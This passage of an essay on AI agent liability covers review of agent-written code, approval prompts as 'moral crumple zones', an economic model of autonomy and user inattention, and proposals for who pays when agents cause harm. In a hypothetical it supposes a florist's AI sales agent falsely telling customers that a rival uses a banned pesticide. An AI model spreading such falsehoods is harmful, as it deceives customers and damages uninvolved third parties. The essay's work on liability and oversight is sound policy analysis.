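Reviewers may be skipping the safer changes. In projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the figures ranged from 8% to 14%. The gap between agents and people has been narrowing.

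Software practitioners also check code differently when AI has written it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 of them to rank eight review activities by how much time each took. Running the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written code. This is a good way to check code, but people can't test an email to a tenant this way.

An AI agent makes it easy to impose the work of checking on someone else. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) argues that software projects need to make the burden on reviewers visible before AI contributions use up their attention. A contributor who submits AI code without reading it saves time, but leaves the reviewer to check it. Shopkeepers who used New York's chatbot were similarly left to check the city's rules themselves.

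### Blaming the person at the prompt

Someone who approves a harmful action may take the blame even if she had no real chance of preventing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

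One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but Elish objects to explanations that ignore how automation had left them unprepared.

If an approval prompt doesn't show what an agent's command does, the employee who approves it has almost no chance of catching an error, and no penalty will make her approval more useful. Much like a disclaimer, her approval can also let her manager shift blame to her, which gives the manager less reason to limit what the agent can do or to buy better checks.

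Making an employee approve an agent's actions only partly protects the employer, who usually has to compensate outsiders for the employee's negligence. The protection is stronger when the approver is a freelancer or a customer, and it can still save managers from internal blame.

Whether it is fair to blame the approver depends on what they could see and stop. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate, where a rejection prevents the action, from an advisory review, where the action can go ahead despite a recorded rejection. A rule that makes the developer liable only if the user supervised the agent would need the same distinction.

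### When more autonomy means less attention

Attention can also fade because a system rarely needs help. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, model a developer that chooses its system's price and how much the system does alone. The user, such as the driver of a partly self-driving car, handles the rest. As the system becomes more autonomous, the user steps in less often but is less alert when she does.

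In their numerical example, each intervention costs the user 40 in effort, plus the harm she causes by being inattentive.

| Autonomy | How often the user steps in | Harm when she does | Development cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy is best overall, even though each intervention does three times as much harm as it would without AI. But a quarter of users don't realise that their attention slips, so they value the system only for the effort it saves. To sell to everyone, the developer has to set a price low enough for these users.

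If users pay for all the harm, the developer earns 11 from the less autonomous system and 7 from the more autonomous one, so it builds the less autonomous system even though the other is better. If the developer pays, it loses 1 on the less autonomous system and earns 1 on the more autonomous one, so developer liability seems to lead to the right choice.

However, a liable developer may raise its price. It can earn 2 by selling the better system for 42, which only users who know their limits will pay. The other quarter of users then do everything by hand. On the same figures, the developer can earn even more, 5.5, by selling the less autonomous system to the aware users for 26, an option the paper doesn't discuss. The total cost is then 44.5, higher than the 41 when users are liable and everyone has the less autonomous system.

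In an extension, all users know their limits and can pay more attention by making an effort. It is then best for the developer to have no liability, as in the model of a doctor who judges the AI's accuracy correctly. Holding users liable for a larger share of the harm makes them pay more attention, but the increase is smaller when the system is more autonomous.

The model assumes that harm occurs only when the human steps in, so it fits a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver better than an agent that publishes a confidential report on its own. If an agent's own steps can do harm, a developer that doesn't pay for the harm may give the agent too much autonomy instead of too little.

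### Who should pay?

Suppose a florist's AI sales agent falsely tells customers that a rival sprays its flowers with a banned pesticide, and the rival loses $50,000 in orders. The rival has no contract with the florist or the agent's developer.

Schneier would hold a florist responsible for messages its AI agent sends, as if an employee had sent them. He argues that a contract signed by a human agent in a company's name binds the company, and that AI agents should be no different. Being held responsible gives the florist a strong reason to limit what the agent may send. California's AB 316 already stops the florist from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

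A florist has less control over an AI sales agent than over a human salesperson. The florist can interview and train a salesperson, who can learn from her mistakes. The florist can also restrict an agent's permissions or stop using it, but only the developer can change the underlying model.

Comparing agents to employees is also less helpful when the agents work for consumers. Schneier mentions Visa's partnership with OpenAI to build agents that buy things for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer doesn't want. If the agent is like an employee, the customer is its employer, so the shop can hold her to the purchase. That protects the shop but doesn't settle whether the customer, Visa or OpenAI should bear the loss.

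Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contracts, needs only targeted changes. He rejects the view that AI is too unpredictable for courts to establish what caused the harm. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in malpractice cases, where nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered with better treatment. He also wants courts to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for such a defect however careful it was, while for a design defect courts usually weigh the product's risks against its benefits.

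Under a duty of care, the florist would pay only if it had supervised the agent less carefully than a reasonable business would. A court that judged this only by whether a person had approved each message would reward a check that may catch very little. It would do better to ask whether the florist had restricted the agent's permissions, used automated checks and kept a log. But only a fifth of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so courts may often have little to examine. A florist that meets the standard also pays nothing for the remaining errors, so it has no reason to use the agent less, even for tasks where the harm from those errors outweighs the benefits.

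Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, prefers contracts that AI systems would negotiate on behalf of the developer and the customer, with terms that fit the risk. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars in liability coverage but offer a hospital much less. Developers who took part would get protection from tort claims. He doesn't intend the scheme for catastrophes, such as an accidental pandemic.

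Contracts could improve supervision of AI agents if the price depended on how closely the user supervised them. A developer could charge less for an agent that needs the user's approval for payments over $500, and could enforce that limit in its own software. This is an advantage over relying on a court, which might not review the user's conduct until two years later.

But the rival takes no part in the negotiation. A reader who commented on the essay made the same objection, that the hard question is what an at-fault developer owes an injured outsider. Ball allows for terms that compensate third parties and for minimum standards set by lawmakers. Outsiders' protection would depend almost entirely on those standards, because the florist and the developer both save money by promising outsiders as little as possible. If the minimum were low, the shield would amount to a disclaimer that binds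 people who never agreed to it.

The proposals conflict less if each applies to a different relationship. The florist could be liable to the rival as an employer would be, while the florist's contract with the developer determines which of them ultimately bears the loss.

### Terms, insurance and deployers who can't pay

Under current terms, users generally bear the losses from an agent's actions. If Anthropic's terms capped the florist's claim at $6,000, as in the earlier example, the florist would have to cover the other $44,000.

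Insurance could fill the gap, and an insurer could insist on logs or on approval for large payments. But some business policies may not cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Such an exclusion gives a florist with plenty of assets more reason to supervise its agent, but if the florist has few assets, it mainly leaves the rival unpaid.

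A florist with only $10,000 to lose bears at most 20% of a $50,000 loss, even if legally liable for all of it. That is less than the 25% share at which approving the irreversible steps became worthwhile in the earlier example. Agents could make this problem more common, because a person with no savings can run dozens of them from a laptop and do as much harm as a large firm.

If developers had to pay whatever the user couldn't, as Hay and Spier suggested for ordinary products, Anthropic or OpenAI would owe the other $40,000. They would then have a reason to restrict what small customers' agents can do, or to require insurance. Lawmakers could also require insurance, as they do for drivers. Either approach would raise the cost of agents for small businesses, including careful ones.

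### What would a review exemption mean for an action?

The EU already has something close to a review exemption for agents' messages. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, developers must design agents to disclose that they are AI and to identify the person they act for. An agent must disclose this to the user who instructs it and to people it is reasonably likely to deal with during a task. It must repeat the disclosure at key steps, such as authorisation, and in every new interaction.

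No one has to disclose that AI wrote a message if a person has "properly" reviewed and sent it and is the recipient's main contact. For example, a landlord who is a tenant's main contact can read an AI agent's draft rejection and send it himself without telling the tenant that AI wrote it.

The name is probably more useful to her than the AI notice because it tells her whom to complain to or sue, which makes the landlord more likely to pay for a mistake. But the guidelines don't cover exchanges between machines that never reach a person. If the florist's agent orders 5,000 roses instead of 500 from a wholesaler's computer, neither system has to identify itself, even though the mistake still causes a loss.

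Lawmakers could extend the review exemption from messages to actions such as payments or deletions, but they would have to define what counts as review. If one click per action were enough, the exemption would reward the kind of approval that failed in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewing the agent's plan and then its irreversible steps looks more promising. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may have rejected a plan only because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, but they were still reading the plans.

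Another option would not require human review, but would let an agent act without disclosing that it is an AI only if a named party accepted liability for whatever it did. This adapts the EU's rule on published text, and nobody appears to have proposed it for agents. It is attractive because the responsible party could rely on software checks as well as human ones.

In the 50-step example, a deployer that accepts full liability would approve the irreversible steps and pay $29 per task in total. A deployer that announces its agent, skips the checks and expects to pay for 10% of the harm would pay $5.90. The deployer would therefore accept liability only if announcing the agent cost it more than $23.10 per task. A cost that high is plausible for a sales agent whose customers dislike talking to AI, but much less plausible for an agent that reorders printer paper, so deployers would still leave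 many agents unsupervised.

If the agent is unannounced, people also won't know to ask for a human or confirm an odd request by phone, and they may not know that anyone has accepted liability. The party named as liable would at least have to be easy to find and able to pay, perhaps through insurance or a deposit.

A simpler rule would keep the disclosure and make the person named in it liable for what the agent does. The EU guidelines already expect agents to name that person, but doing so doesn't by itself create a duty to pay. Under this rule, deployers couldn't avoid liability by announcing that their agent is AI, and the people dealing with it would know both that they should be careful and who would pay if something went wrong.
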